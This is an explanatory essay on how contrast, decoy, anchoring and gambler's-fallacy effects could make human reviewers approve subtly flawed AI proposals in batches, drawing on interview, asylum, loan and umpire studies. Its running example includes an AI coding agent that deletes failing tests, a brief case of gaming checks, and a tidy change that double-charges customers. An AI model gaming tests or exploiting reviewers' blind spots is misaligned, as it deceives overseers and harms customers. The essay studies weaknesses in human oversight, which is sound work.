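# Contrast and decoy effects when people review batches of AI proposals

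## What is the concern about reviewing AI proposals in batches?

The concern is that the obviously bad proposals in a batch make the subtly bad ones look good. People who oversee AI systems now review code changes, plans, drafts or labels by the dozen, deciding in one sitting which to accept. This setting could produce contrast effects and decoy effects, in which people judge something differently because of the other things around it. For example, a mid-grey square looks lighter on black paper than on white, and an ordinary job candidate can look strong straight after a hopeless one. Psychologists have studied such effects for decades in perception, shopping and hiring.

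Suppose a developer at an online shop reviews ten code changes that an AI coding agent wrote overnight. Four are plainly broken: one doesn't compile, one deletes the tests that kept failing, one edits the wrong file, and one stops halfway through a function. Five are fine. The remaining one, the retry change, resends a payment request to the bank when the request fails. It's tidy, passes every test, and does what the developer asked for. But sometimes the bank has already taken the money and only its reply got lost, so the second request charges the customer twice. The developer ought to reject the retry change, but may think it's good work after seeing the four broken ones.

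A *proposal* is any AI output that a reviewer has to decide on, and a *batch* is the proposals that one reviewer judges in one sitting. The retry change is a *plausible flawed proposal*, meaning that it should be rejected but its fault isn't obvious. Approving it would be a *false approval*. The *prevalence* of flawed proposals in this batch is one half (the four broken changes plus the retry change, out of ten).

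The causal question is then fairly exact. Keep the retry change fixed, character for character, along with its place in the batch and the instructions to the reviewer. Change only its company, by swapping the four broken changes for four sound ones. Does the chance of approval move? In symbols, the effect is

Δ = P(approve the retry change | four broken companions) − P(approve the retry change | four sound companions)

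and the worry is that Δ is above zero. Nobody can review the same change twice with fresh eyes, so an experimenter would need many developers and would have to assign the two batches at random.

This is narrower than asking whether bad batches lead to bad outcomes. If a weaker agent writes twice as many plausible flawed proposals and reviewers still approve a fifth of them, false approvals double even though the reviewers' judgement hasn't changed. Deleting the four broken changes instead of swapping them is also a different comparison, because it shortens the batch and leaves the developer less tired. The sign of Δ isn't obvious in advance. Four broken changes are evidence that the agent is performing badly that night, so a sensible reviewer might read the rest with more suspicion, which would make Δ negative.

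### How much AI output people now review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output with AI. Developers there submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague would normally look over before they join the shared code. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship. Their volume had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

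The company coped mostly by handing review to *AI reviewers*, language models that approve, reject or score proposals. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The remaining human review also became less detailed. The share of pull requests with a written human comment dropped from about 39% to 21%, and the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled.

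This did no visible harm, as the share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat or fell slightly. But developers revert a change only if someone notices the fault, and the retry change could sit in a codebase for months before anyone did. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't cap spending on it, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average. They measured reviewers' load per month rather than per sitting, so their data don't show how many proposals a reviewer typically judges back to back.

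Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that 61% received no review. AI agents alone reviewed most of the rest. Humans took part in reviewing about one in six, sometimes by giving instructions to an agent.

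Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic gives the figure as a reason to let the agent run with fewer prompts, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. That may be true, but the figure alone doesn't show it, because most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a reviewer who sees mostly sound proposals should approve nearly all of them.

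### Approving from a queue, choosing from a set

The developer in the example works through a *queue*, reviewing ten proposals one at a time and accepting or rejecting each on its own, so all ten could pass, or none. In a *side-by-side set*, the agent instead shows alternatives on one screen, for example three versions of the same fix, and the developer picks one or ranks them.

The key factor in a queue is the *approval threshold*, the level of perceived quality above which the reviewer says yes. Code reviewers rarely write this level down, but some organisations fix it by rule. *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) analyses German study-grant interviews in which interviewers rate each candidate from one to ten, and an eight or higher counts as a yes.

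A *contrast effect* is a shift in judgement away from the quality of the surrounding items. If the developer would rate the retry change a seven among sound changes but an eight after bad ones, and the approval threshold is eight, then contrast has produced a false approval. The same one-point shift wouldn't change the decision on a proposal rated three or nine, so the effect matters most for proposals near the threshold. Contrast only requires something to compare against, so it can arise both in a queue, where the developer remembers the last few proposals, and in a side-by-side set, where a neighbouring proposal is on the screen.

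In a run of yes-or-no decisions, contrast can show up as *negative autocorrelation*, meaning that yeses and noes alternate more often than the cases warrant. Radbruch and Schiprowski found that study-grant candidates were about 15% less likely to get a yes vote if the candidate just before them had received one. Other biases can produce the same pattern, such as the feeling that a no is due after several yeses.

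*Assimilation* is the opposite effect, in which a judgment shifts towards the surrounding items. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* cites a finding that singers in the "Idol" television contests were more likely to get a poor evaluation after a weak contestant than after a strong one. Assimilation would make the developer more likely to reject the retry change because of the bad proposals around it.

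Both effects can operate at once. Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, had 25 women rate photographs of men's faces from one to eight, and separated the influence of the previous *face* (using scores from a different group of raters) from that of the previous *rating*. Each extra point of attractiveness in the previous face lowered the next rating by about 0.23 points, while each extra point in the previous rating raised it by about 0.21. Since attractive faces also tend to get high ratings, multiplying through the average coefficients leaves a net effect of roughly zero. Someone who only compared ratings after attractive faces with ratings after unattractive ones might therefore miss both biases. It is unknown whether the same would happen with broken code.

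*Anchoring* is the pull of an initial value or first impression on a later estimate. If the agent's description of the retry change opens with the words "low risk", the developer may start from that judgment and adjust too little. Anchoring overlaps with assimilation, but the main difference is that the initial value can come from something other than another proposal. Huang and colleagues attributed the assimilation in their data to people anchoring on their own previous rating.

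The *decoy effect* can occur when proposals are shown side by side. Suppose the agent offers two fixes for failed payments. The first is the retry change, which takes twelve lines. The second gives every payment its own number so that the bank can ignore repeats, which is more thorough but takes ninety lines. Some developers will prefer the shorter fix and others the more thorough one. Now add a third fix that does slightly less than the retry change and takes forty lines. It is worse than the retry change on both counts, but still shorter than the ninety-line fix. If more developers now choose the retry change, that is a decoy effect, with the retry change as the *target*, the ninety-line fix as the *competitor* and the third fix as the *decoy*.

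*Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which people chose between six dollars and a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. A separate group could also choose a plain pen. Only 2% of them did, but the share who took the nice pen rose to 46%.

That result breaks a basic rule of rational choice, *regularity*, which Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, state as follows: adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing one that was already there. For the pens,

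P(nice pen | money, nice pen, plain pen) ≤ P(nice pen | money, nice pen)

and 46% is more than 36%. The definition only makes sense where options compete for a single choice. In an ordinary queue they don't, because a yes to one proposal doesn't use up the yes for another, so there's no competitor for the target to gain on. (A queue with a quota, such as "merge the best three today", is really a choice that the reviewer makes slowly.)

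A decoy must also be clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor. Code that doesn't compile is clearly worse than both, so the four broken changes in the developer's batch wouldn't strictly count as decoys even if they appeared on the same screen. They could still make the retry change look better by contrast.

### More lenient, or worse at telling sound from flawed

Suppose an experiment found more false approvals in batches that included obviously bad proposals. The reviewers might have become more willing to approve any proposal, sound or flawed, or they might have become worse at telling the two apart.

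Signal detection theory, a framework for studying yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, puts a number on each. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it for people who check AI outputs. They distinguish *sensitivity*, how well someone detects errors, from *response bias*, how readily someone reports an error given the evidence they perceive. Let H be the share of sound proposals that a reviewer approves, and F the share of flawed ones (the false approval rate). Then

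d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)  and  c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A lower c means more leniency. (Some researchers count a rejection as the "hit", and for them the sign of c flips.) Here is an invented reviewer in three conditions:

| Condition | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | d′ | c |
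|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| More lenient | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Worse at discriminating | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

False approvals nearly double in both of the lower rows, but the lenient reviewer also approves more sound proposals, while the confused reviewer approves fewer. So an experiment that tracked only the retry change couldn't tell leniency from confusion. Overall accuracy wouldn't distinguish them either. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI reviewer's accuracy can change because the reviewer has become better at telling cases apart or because it has become more suspicious, and that these causes call for different remedies.

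A simple contrast effect should produce a result like the middle row, because the badly broken changes make the sound changes look better along with the retry change. A developer who seems "lenient" may have lowered their standard, or may have kept the same standard while every change looked half a point better. We can't tell which from yes-or-no decisions alone. If the broken changes tire the developer instead, a result like the bottom row seems more likely.

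People's leniency can shift without any visible change in performance, so an accuracy score can fail to reveal it. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Those who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than those who worked without AI. Their decision threshold (c) was lower by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 with an explanation as well. Sensitivity and accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions. The experiment varied the kind of AI help, not the quality of neighbouring items, so it is not evidence of contrast effects.

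In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), leniency toward AI advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt when the person is more accurate. The problem with being lenient toward a proposal because it appears beside worse ones is that their flaws are the wrong reason for leniency. For example, whether the retry change charges customers twice doesn't depend on whether another change compiles.

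### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of judgement: job and scholarship interviews, court decisions, essay marking and consumer choice. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people judge the same flawed AI proposal differently when the proposals around it are obviously bad rather than sound. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It gave 2,784 people ten AI suggestions each to check, with the first three either all right or all wrong. Starting with wrong suggestions made no meaningful difference to how many later errors people let through. This is some evidence against the concern, but the suggestions were figures from company emissions tables, and the planted errors, such as a number from the wrong year, were much less obvious than code that doesn't compile.

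Radbruch and Schiprowski, on the other hand, found clear contrast effects across about 37,000 real admission and hiring interviews. The study-grant interviewers had CVs, school records and letters of recommendation to read beforehand, but they couldn't check a rating of someone's ambition on the spot, as a developer can check code by running the tests. Neighbouring proposals should therefore influence a developer's judgment less, except when the tests all pass but the fault is still there, as with the retry change.

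## Why would one proposal change the judgement of another?

The simplest explanation is that the developer compares the changes. They have no fixed scale for code quality, so they judge the retry change partly by how it differs from what they just saw, and it looks good next to code that doesn't compile. But an approval after several rejections can have other causes. The developer may feel that a good change is due, may expect to approve about half the batch, or may have concluded that the agent can't do any better. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a break after each broken change might weaken the comparison, but it wouldn't help a developer who expects to approve half the batch.

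### Comparison with a remembered benchmark

Radbruch and Schiprowski explain the contrast effects in their interview data with a short formula:

V = q + s(q − b)

Here V is the reviewer's judgement, q is the quality the reviewer perceives, b is a benchmark the reviewer draws from memory, and s is the weight of the difference between q and b. If the item is as good as the benchmark, V equals q, so the benchmark doesn't distort the judgement.

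Suppose the retry change has a perceived quality of 6 out of 10, s is 0.2, and the approval threshold is 6.5. If the developer compares it with a broken change of quality 2, V is 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.8, so the retry change passes. If they compare it with a sound change of quality 8, V is 6 + 0.2 × (−2) = 5.6, so the retry change fails.

Raising the benchmark has the same effect as raising the threshold. A change needs a perceived quality of at least 5.75 to pass when the benchmark is 2, and at least 6.75 when it is 8. So the benchmark affects the decision only for changes between those two levels, whether they are sound or flawed.

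The benchmark will usually be a blend of several memories:

b = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃ + …

where q₁ is the quality of the last item, q₂ that of the one before it, and so on. Each weight w is that item's similarity to the current one, divided by the total similarity of all the recalled items, so the weights add up to one. Similarity includes closeness in time as well as likeness of content.

Suppose the similarity halves with every step back, and the developer has seen two sound changes of quality 8 and then a broken one of quality 2. The weights are 4/7 for the broken change and 2/7 and 1/7 for the sound ones, which gives a benchmark of about 4.6. The retry change then scores 6.3 and fails. If the last two changes were broken, the benchmark drops to about 2.9, and the retry change scores 6.6 and passes. On these invented numbers, it takes two broken changes in a row for the retry change to pass.

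Since the weights are shares of a total, memories compete, which psychologists call *interference*. Radbruch and Schiprowski mention research in which people continued to remember where they had parked unless they had since parked somewhere else. Similarly, the broken change should lose influence when other reviews come between it and the retry change, and not only because time passes. Memories also compete on how similar their content is to the change under review. A broken change to the payment code should influence the judgement of the retry change more than a broken change to the help pages would, but that influence should be smaller if the developer has also just reviewed a good change to the payment code.

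I've kept s fixed so far, but in the full model it grows as the difference becomes more noticeable, up to a ceiling. If s were 0.05 for a gap of one point and 0.2 for a gap of four, a slightly weak benchmark of 5 would lift the retry change by only 0.05 points, while a very weak benchmark of 2 would lift it by 0.8, which is sixteen times the lift for four times the gap. The theory therefore implies that obviously bad proposals distort judgement far more than mediocre ones.

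Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer built the model in *Memory, Attention, and Choice* (2020) to explain what people will pay for things. In their main example, a traveller used to paying one dollar for a bottle of water in town is shocked that it costs four at the airport. A frequent flyer remembers the prices at other airports, so four dollars seems normal.

In their version the item under judgement also calls up memories of similar items, which pulls the benchmark towards it. Under some simplifying assumptions,

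b = (m + kq) / (1 + k)

where m is the average of everything in memory, and k is larger for people whose past experience has been more varied. Bordalo and colleagues derive this for prices, but the same algebra would apply to quality. With m = 2, q = 6 and k = 1, the benchmark is 4 instead of 2, and the retry change scores 6.4 and fails. So a developer who has seen this agent produce everything from garbage to excellent work should be harder to impress with code that merely compiles. Radbruch and Schiprowski leave this feature out, and define similarity by time and by the candidates' characteristics.

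### Position in the whole batch

An older account doesn't involve the previous item in particular. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965 that people judge an item by its place among all the items they have in mind. His *range-frequency theory* combines two measures of that place:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's position between the worst and the best, (q − worst) / (best − worst). F is the share of the other items that rank below it, (rank − 1) / (N − 1), where N is the number of items in the batch and the lowest item has rank 1. The weight w is often close to one half. Multiplying J by ten gives a mark out of ten.

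Here is the retry change, with its quality still at 6 and w at one half, in three batches of five:

| Qualities in the batch | R | F | Mark out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, **6**, 9 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 6.9 |
| 1, **6**, 7, 8, 9 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 4.4 |
| 5, **6**, 7, 8, 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The middle row replaces two of the top row's bad changes with good ones. The worst and best stay the same, so R doesn't change, but the retry change falls from second place to fourth and would no longer clear a threshold of 6.5. The bottom row also replaces the remaining bad change, which narrows the range.

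A mark of 2.5 is implausibly low for a decent-looking piece of code. The formula gives this mark because it is calculated as if the developer had never seen any code besides these five changes. A real developer remembers much worse code from earlier work, which would widen the range and raise the mark.

The range part also means that a terrible change can both raise the retry change's rating and make it look closer to sound work. In the bottom row, the retry change and its neighbour of quality 7 are a quarter of the range apart. In the middle row, where one terrible change widens the range, they are only an eighth of it apart. If the developer's judgements are as noisy as before, the developer would then be worse at discriminating (a lower d′) as well as more lenient.

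Recent research on colour perception gives some support to the frequency part. In two experiments, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated the finding that changing how often "blue" items appear shifts which colours people call blue. Range-frequency theory could predict the size and timing of the shift, but so could a rival theory of moving decision criteria, so the result doesn't show that people rank what they see. Judging a colour also differs from judging a proposal, which can have hidden bugs.

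Harry Helson's *adaptation level* theory, from the 1940s, is simpler. It holds that people judge each new item by its distance from a neutral point, which is roughly a weighted average of what they have encountered. Its predictions differ from Parducci's when bad items get worse but the range and the judged item's rank stay the same. If the 2 and the 3 in the top row above became 1s, the average would drop from 4.2 to 3.6, and Helson's theory predicts that the retry change would look better. Parducci's predicts no difference, because the range and the retry change's rank would be the same as before.

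Neither formula includes the order of the items. Order still matters a little in a queue, because the developer can't compare the retry change with a proposal they haven't opened yet. But unlike the recall model, both formulas predict that once the developer has seen several proposals, a broken one from four places ago will count as much as one seen just now.

### Why the effect can go the other way

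These accounts all predict contrast, but anchoring predicts assimilation. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The typical estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people adjusting too little from the first number. In the same way, a developer who has just given a broken change a 2 might score the next change too low.

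Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed a different mechanism, *selective accessibility*. Comparing something with an anchor brings certain facts to mind, and those facts are still in mind when the person makes the actual judgement. If the developer has just found a change that hides its errors, they may ask whether the retry change hides errors too. They then look for faults, and the faults they find lower its mark. The assimilation would be useful here, since it might lead them to the double charge. Strack and Mussweiler also found that the effect could reverse into contrast when the two things people judged were different enough and the facts that came to mind weren't representative of the second one.

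The model of Bordalo and colleagues can produce both directions, because in its original form the judgement starts at the benchmark and not at the item:

V = b + s(q − b)

With s at 0.5, the retry change scores 4 after a change of quality 2, and 7 after a change of quality 8, which is assimilation. With s at 1.2, it scores 6.8 and 5.6, as in the first worked example. The two formulas are the same except that the weight in this one is larger by one. Radbruch and Schiprowski in effect ruled out weights below one. They argue that an interviewer's job is to tell candidates apart, so even small differences will catch their attention. They also tried the version that allows assimilation, and it fitted their data slightly less well. Their argument seems reasonable for interviewers, but a developer reviewing the fortieth change of the day may not be paying that kind of attention, so assimilation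 is harder to exclude.

Since s grows with the gap, the original model predicts assimilation to items that are slightly worse and contrast with items that are much worse. Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *Mental Construal Processes*, reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. They argue that to evaluate anything, people need a mental picture of it and a mental picture of some standard. A bad example lowers the judgement if it becomes part of the picture of the thing being judged, and raises it if it becomes part of the standard.

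In an experiment about German politicians, thinking about a politician caught in a scandal made people trust politicians in general less, but trust every *individual* politician they rated more. The scandalous politician is part of the group, so he affects people's picture of it, but when they judge someone else he can only serve as a comparison.

The parallel with AI proposals is close. Four broken changes should lower the developer's opinion of the agent, or of the night's work as a whole, and could still raise their opinion of the retry change. Someone who asks the developer "how is the agent doing?" would hear a harsh answer and might conclude that the review had become stricter, when the approvals had become looser. (Whether the low opinion of the agent then feeds back into the individual decisions is a separate matter, and a later section takes it up.)

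Several things affect which picture the bad item joins, according to Schwarz and Bless:

- **Extremity.** Moderate examples share more features with the item and tend to produce assimilation, while extreme ones tend to produce contrast.
- **Shared labels.** In one study, people's ratings of two others' attractiveness moved together if both had the same college major, and apart if they didn't.
- **Boundaries.** New students who recalled a good or bad event from the past two years rated their current life in line with it. When the instructions added that this was before they came to university, the effect reversed.
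- **Presentation.** The same face got better ratings when it followed less attractive faces, but worse ratings when it appeared in a pair with one.

The result with faces suggests that a side-by-side display doesn't always produce the stronger contrast. If it carried over to code, a broken change might make the retry change look worse when both are on the same screen, but would make it look better when the broken change came one step earlier in a queue. I wouldn't rely on this too heavily, because people take in a face at a glance but read code line by line.

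Theories differ on how similarity affects the contrast. In the recall model, a similar item comes to mind more easily and so strengthens the contrast, whereas in the account of Schwarz and Bless it blends with the item under judgement and weakens or reverses the contrast. Whether the two accounts conflict depends partly on what the items have in common. A change that does the same job as the retry change but does it terribly should produce strong contrast on either account, because it is easy to recall and hard to mistake for the retry change. A change that does the same job slightly badly could produce either effect. A common label, such as "written by the same agent last night", should favour assimilation for Schwarz and Bless but contrast in the recall model.

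The size of the effect is easier to predict. People rated individual politicians as more trustworthy after thinking about one scandalous politician than after thinking about that politician and several decent ones. The decent ones made the standard of comparison less extreme. So the five sound changes mixed in with the four broken ones should already reduce the effect somewhat.

### When an approval feels due

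The developer might also approve the retry change even if it looks no better to them. In the *gambler's fallacy*, people expect chance to even out quickly, so black seems due after four reds at roulette. After four rejections, a developer may expect the fifth change to be good. Suppose they normally expect a 6 but now expect an 8, and their final score is weighted 70% on what they see and 30% on what they expected. The retry change still looks like a 6, but they score it 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6, and it passes.

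Expectations matter most when the evidence is weak. If a test proved that the retry change charges customers twice, the 30% would fall to almost zero.

*Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) favours the fallacy over contrast as the explanation for the alternating decisions of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, though it can't completely rule out contrast. The fallacy can apparently affect decisions even when people aren't comparing quality. *Gambler's Fallacy Biases Sequential Decision-Making* analyses 9.2 million trips by taxi drivers, who could bid for bookings or look for passengers on the street. Bookings paid more, but customers sometimes cancelled. After a cancelled booking, a driver's next trip was more likely to be another booking, as if a second cancellation had become less likely.

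An informal quota can produce the same alternation. Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, suggest that people who judge a long stream of cases treat each day's cases as a separate group, and try to make the judgements within each group match the mix they expect overall. An interviewer who expects to recommend half of all applicants will avoid recommending more than half of those they see on any one day, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Want to Ace That Interview?* explains. If the first three candidates of the day are strong, the fourth is therefore less likely to be recommended.

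The quota can also make approval more likely. If the developer expects to merge about six changes out of ten, and the four broken ones come first, all six that remain, including the retry change, have to pass for the night to look normal. The developer may approve the retry change because a fifth rejection would feel excessive, even if they don't overrate it or believe that a good change is due.

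Both of these explanations depend on the reviewer's earlier decisions, while contrast depends on the quality of the earlier proposals. The two differ mainly in timing. A reviewer who falls for the gambler's fallacy responds to the latest run, so four rejections in a row matter more than four scattered ones. A reviewer with a quota keeps a running total and feels more pressure as the session nears its end.

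### When a relative judgement is the right one

A developer who is new to the agent may not know what to expect from it. In that case four broken changes are informative, and lowering the bar may be a reasonable response. Suppose the developer's standard is the average quality they believe the agent can reach. They begin at 6.5, with as much confidence as if they had already seen n changes. After four changes of quality 2, the updated standard is

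(6.5n + 4 × 2) / (n + 4)

With n at 10, the standard drops to 5.2 and the retry change passes, but with n at 100, it drops only to 6.3 and the retry change still fails. So if learning causes the effect, it should fade with experience. The order of the four changes should also not matter, because each is equally good evidence. And changes whose quality is clear should shift the standard more than ambiguous ones.

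This sort of learning is sensible if the aim is to get the best work the agent can produce, but it doesn't help if the aim is to charge customers once.

Whether comparison is a mistake depends on the same distinction. When places are limited, an item should be judged by its rank. If the team has time to test only three changes before a release, and four broken changes replace four sound ones, the retry change faces less competition and *should* have a better chance of making the list. Even then, adding broken changes without removing any sound ones should make no difference, because the broken ones don't merit a place. A change can also be among the best three and still be unsafe to release.

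Where the standard is fixed, as in most code review, an item's neighbours shouldn't matter. The study-grant programme that Radbruch and Schiprowski examined had no quota for each workshop. A candidate needed at least two yes votes and 23 points in total from three assessors. The consulting firm in their other dataset hired on a rolling basis and had no quota for each interview day. So in both places a weak neighbour gave a candidate an advantage that the rules gave no reason for.

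### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful comparison is between two proposals that the developer rejects, one hopeless and one that only just falls short. If the retry change does better after the hopeless one, neither a quota nor a simple gambler's fallacy can explain the difference, because the developer rejected both proposals. Contrast can explain it, but the same pattern could also appear if the developer expects quality, and not just decisions, to even out. The length of the run is a better test for separating those two explanations.

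The effects of similarity and breaks don't settle whether the gambler's fallacy or the recall model is the better explanation. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found more alternation between cases that were alike or close together in time, but they still favour the gambler's fallacy. Radbruch and Schiprowski reply, in effect, that someone committing the fallacy would produce this pattern only if they kept separate expectations for each kind of candidate. People might do that, just as a roulette player doesn't expect reds at one casino to affect the wheel at another, but the recall model doesn't require this extra assumption.

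More than one of these causes may affect the same developer. The table gives each cause's prediction, in its simplest form, for a retry change that follows bad proposals.

| Explanation | Previous quality or previous decision? | Order or average? | After a break | When the proposals are alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled benchmark | Quality, even if the decision is the same | Latest counts most | Weaker | Stronger contrast |
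| Range-frequency, adaptation level | Quality | Whole batch, in any order | Unchanged, unless a new batch begins | No clear prediction |
| Anchoring | Quality or the last mark given, with the *opposite* effect | Latest counts most | Probably weaker | Stronger assimilation |
| Gambler's fallacy | Decision | Latest run, and longer runs count more | Unchanged, unless a new run begins | Unchanged |
| Informal quota | Decision | Running total | Unchanged until the next session | Unchanged |
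| Learning the standard | Quality | Average, in any order | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless standards differ by type |

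## Do interviewers, judges and loan officers favour the case that follows a weak one?

Usually they do, though often only slightly. Interviewers, asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires are all more likely to say yes after a no than after another yes, by between 0.5 and 23 percentage points. It's less clear how much of this comes from comparing one case with the next. *Lowering the Playing Field* (Kessler, Low and Shan, 2022) found that when employers rated résumés in random order, the quality of the previous résumé had no detectable effect on their ratings.

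Psychologists have looked for contrast effects in this kind of judgement since at least the 1970s. Radbruch and Schiprowski cite laboratory studies by Wexley and colleagues (1972) on employment interviews, and by Pepitone and DiNubile (1976) on how serious a crime seems. Laboratory judgements don't decide whether anyone gets a job or goes to prison, but most of the evidence below comes from experienced people doing their normal work.

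### Interviews in random order

To show that a weak candidate helps the next one, researchers need candidates to appear in an order unrelated to their quality. If an organiser tended to alternate strong and weak candidates, acceptances and rejections would also tend to alternate, even if the interviewers judged every candidate accurately.

In the German study-grant programme, interviewers see candidates in a nearly random order. At each two-day workshop, about 48 first-year students meet eight interviewers. Candidates and interviewers get ID numbers more or less at random, and these determine who meets whom and when under a fixed timetable. Each interviewer sees 12 candidates, and the data cover 29,466 interviews. The consulting firm supplied another 8,423 interviews. Its HR department sets the timetable, and an interviewer typically sees three candidates in a day. Radbruch and Schiprowski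 found that in both places the quality of one candidate did not predict the quality of the next.

They also needed a measure of quality that contrast hadn't already distorted. Every candidate gets three independent assessments, so for each interviewer's rating they averaged the other two, which came from assessors who had seen the candidate after different people. This measure is noisy and correlates with the interviewer's own rating at only 0.36 for the grants and 0.25 for the jobs, but two referees of the same economics paper agree no better.

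When the previous candidate's measured quality was one standard deviation higher, the current candidate's rating was 0.09 standard deviations lower at the grant programme and 0.12 lower at the firm. When the current candidate's own quality was one standard deviation higher, their rating was 0.35 higher at the grant programme and 0.23 higher at the firm. The previous candidate's quality therefore had about a quarter as much effect as the current candidate's own at the grant programme and about half as much at the firm, though it should have had none.

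At the grant programme, where 37% of interviews ended in a yes, a candidate was about 6 percentage points less likely to get a yes if the previous candidate had got one than if they had got a no. At the firm, where the average was 31%, the gap was 13 points. Radbruch and Schiprowski report these gaps as relative drops of 15% and 40%.

Such figures combine the advantage of following a weak candidate with the penalty for following a strong one. Chen and colleagues give a way to separate them. Let a be the overall share of yeses and d the drop after a yes. If the overall share would be the same without the bias, then

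P(yes after a no) = a + d·a  and  P(yes after a yes) = a − d(1 − a)

For the grants, this gives an acceptance rate of about 39% after a rejection and 33% after an acceptance. For the jobs, it gives 35% and 22%. Following a rejected candidate therefore raises the chance of acceptance by about 2 points at the programme and 4 at the firm, and the rest of the gap comes from the lower chance after an accepted one. Rejections are more common than acceptances in both places, so the rate after a rejection is closer to the overall rate.

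The bias reverses a share 2d·a(1 − a) of all decisions, or about 3% for the grants and 6% for the jobs. These reversals split evenly between extra approvals and extra rejections. Only the extra approvals can be false approvals, and some of those will have gone to candidates who deserved approval.

Having three assessors only partly cancels this out. One more yes among the two candidates seen just before a person in the interviews cut that person's final chance of a grant or a job by about a fifth.

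The grant interviewers could also revise their ratings after seeing everyone, and they apparently did, because a candidate's rating also depended on the candidates who came later. But the previous candidate still had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate. A developer who looks back over the whole batch before merging anything might likewise correct only part of the effect.

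### What makes the previous candidate matter more

The previous decision had the most influence early in the sequence. At the grant programme, the drop after a yes was about 10 points in the second and third interviews but only 3 points in the last three. At the firm, it fell from about 15 points in the second interview to 9 in the third. Most of the difference between the two organisations may therefore come from the length of their sequences. If code review works the same way, a broken change just before the retry change would improve its chances of approval more at the start of the night's batch than in eighth place.

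A break of an hour or more between interviews roughly halved the effect, and an overnight break almost removed it. But whether another interview came in between mattered more than how much time had passed. Radbruch and Schiprowski found that the previous candidate had more influence, even after a gap of more than 90 minutes, than the candidate before that had within 90 minutes.

The drop after a yes also depended on relative similarity. The researchers counted how many of four characteristics two candidates shared: gender, field of study, migration background, and being the first in the family to go to university. The drop was about 8 points when the previous candidate had more in common with the current one than the candidate before that did, and about 2 points when the previous candidate had less in common. This fits the recall model, in which memories compete.

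Interviewers who had worked at three or more earlier workshops showed the same effect as beginners, and so did those with extra training. Age and managerial responsibility didn't reduce it either. An engineer with years of code review experience may be just as prone to contrast effects as a new one, although the studies of judges and loan officers give more reason to think experience helps.

The most relevant result for batches with obviously bad proposals is that the effect was larger when neighbouring candidates differed more in quality. At the grant programme, an extra standard deviation in the previous candidate's quality lowered the next candidate's chance of a yes by 1.2 percentage points when the two were fairly close in quality, and by 3 points when they were further apart than the median pair. At the firm, the figures were 1.6 points (too small to distinguish from zero) and 6.7 points.

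This supports the idea that very bad items distort judgement more than mediocre ones, but only within a narrow range of quality. The grant candidates came from the top 2.5% of their school year, and the firm's HR department had already screened its applicants, so neither dataset included anyone as clearly unacceptable as code that doesn't compile. As the gap widens further, the effect could keep growing, or it could shrink if a change is so broken that the developer no longer sees it as the same kind of thing as the retry change.

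### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen and colleagues looked for the same alternation in three other kinds of work. This table sets their results beside those from the interviews.

| Decision | Drop in the chance of a yes after a yes | Where the effect was stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Study grant (Radbruch and Schiprowski) | 6 points | 10 points early in the sequence |
| Consulting job (Radbruch and Schiprowski) | 13 points | 15 points in the second interview |
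| Asylum (Chen and colleagues) | 0.5 points | 3.3 points for similar cases on the same day, among judges who neither grant nor deny nearly everything |
| Loan, with no pay for accuracy (Chen and colleagues) | 8 points | 23 points for officers who approve between 30% and 70% of files |
| Baseball strike (Chen and colleagues) | 0.9 points | 2.1 points after two strikes in a row, compared with two balls |

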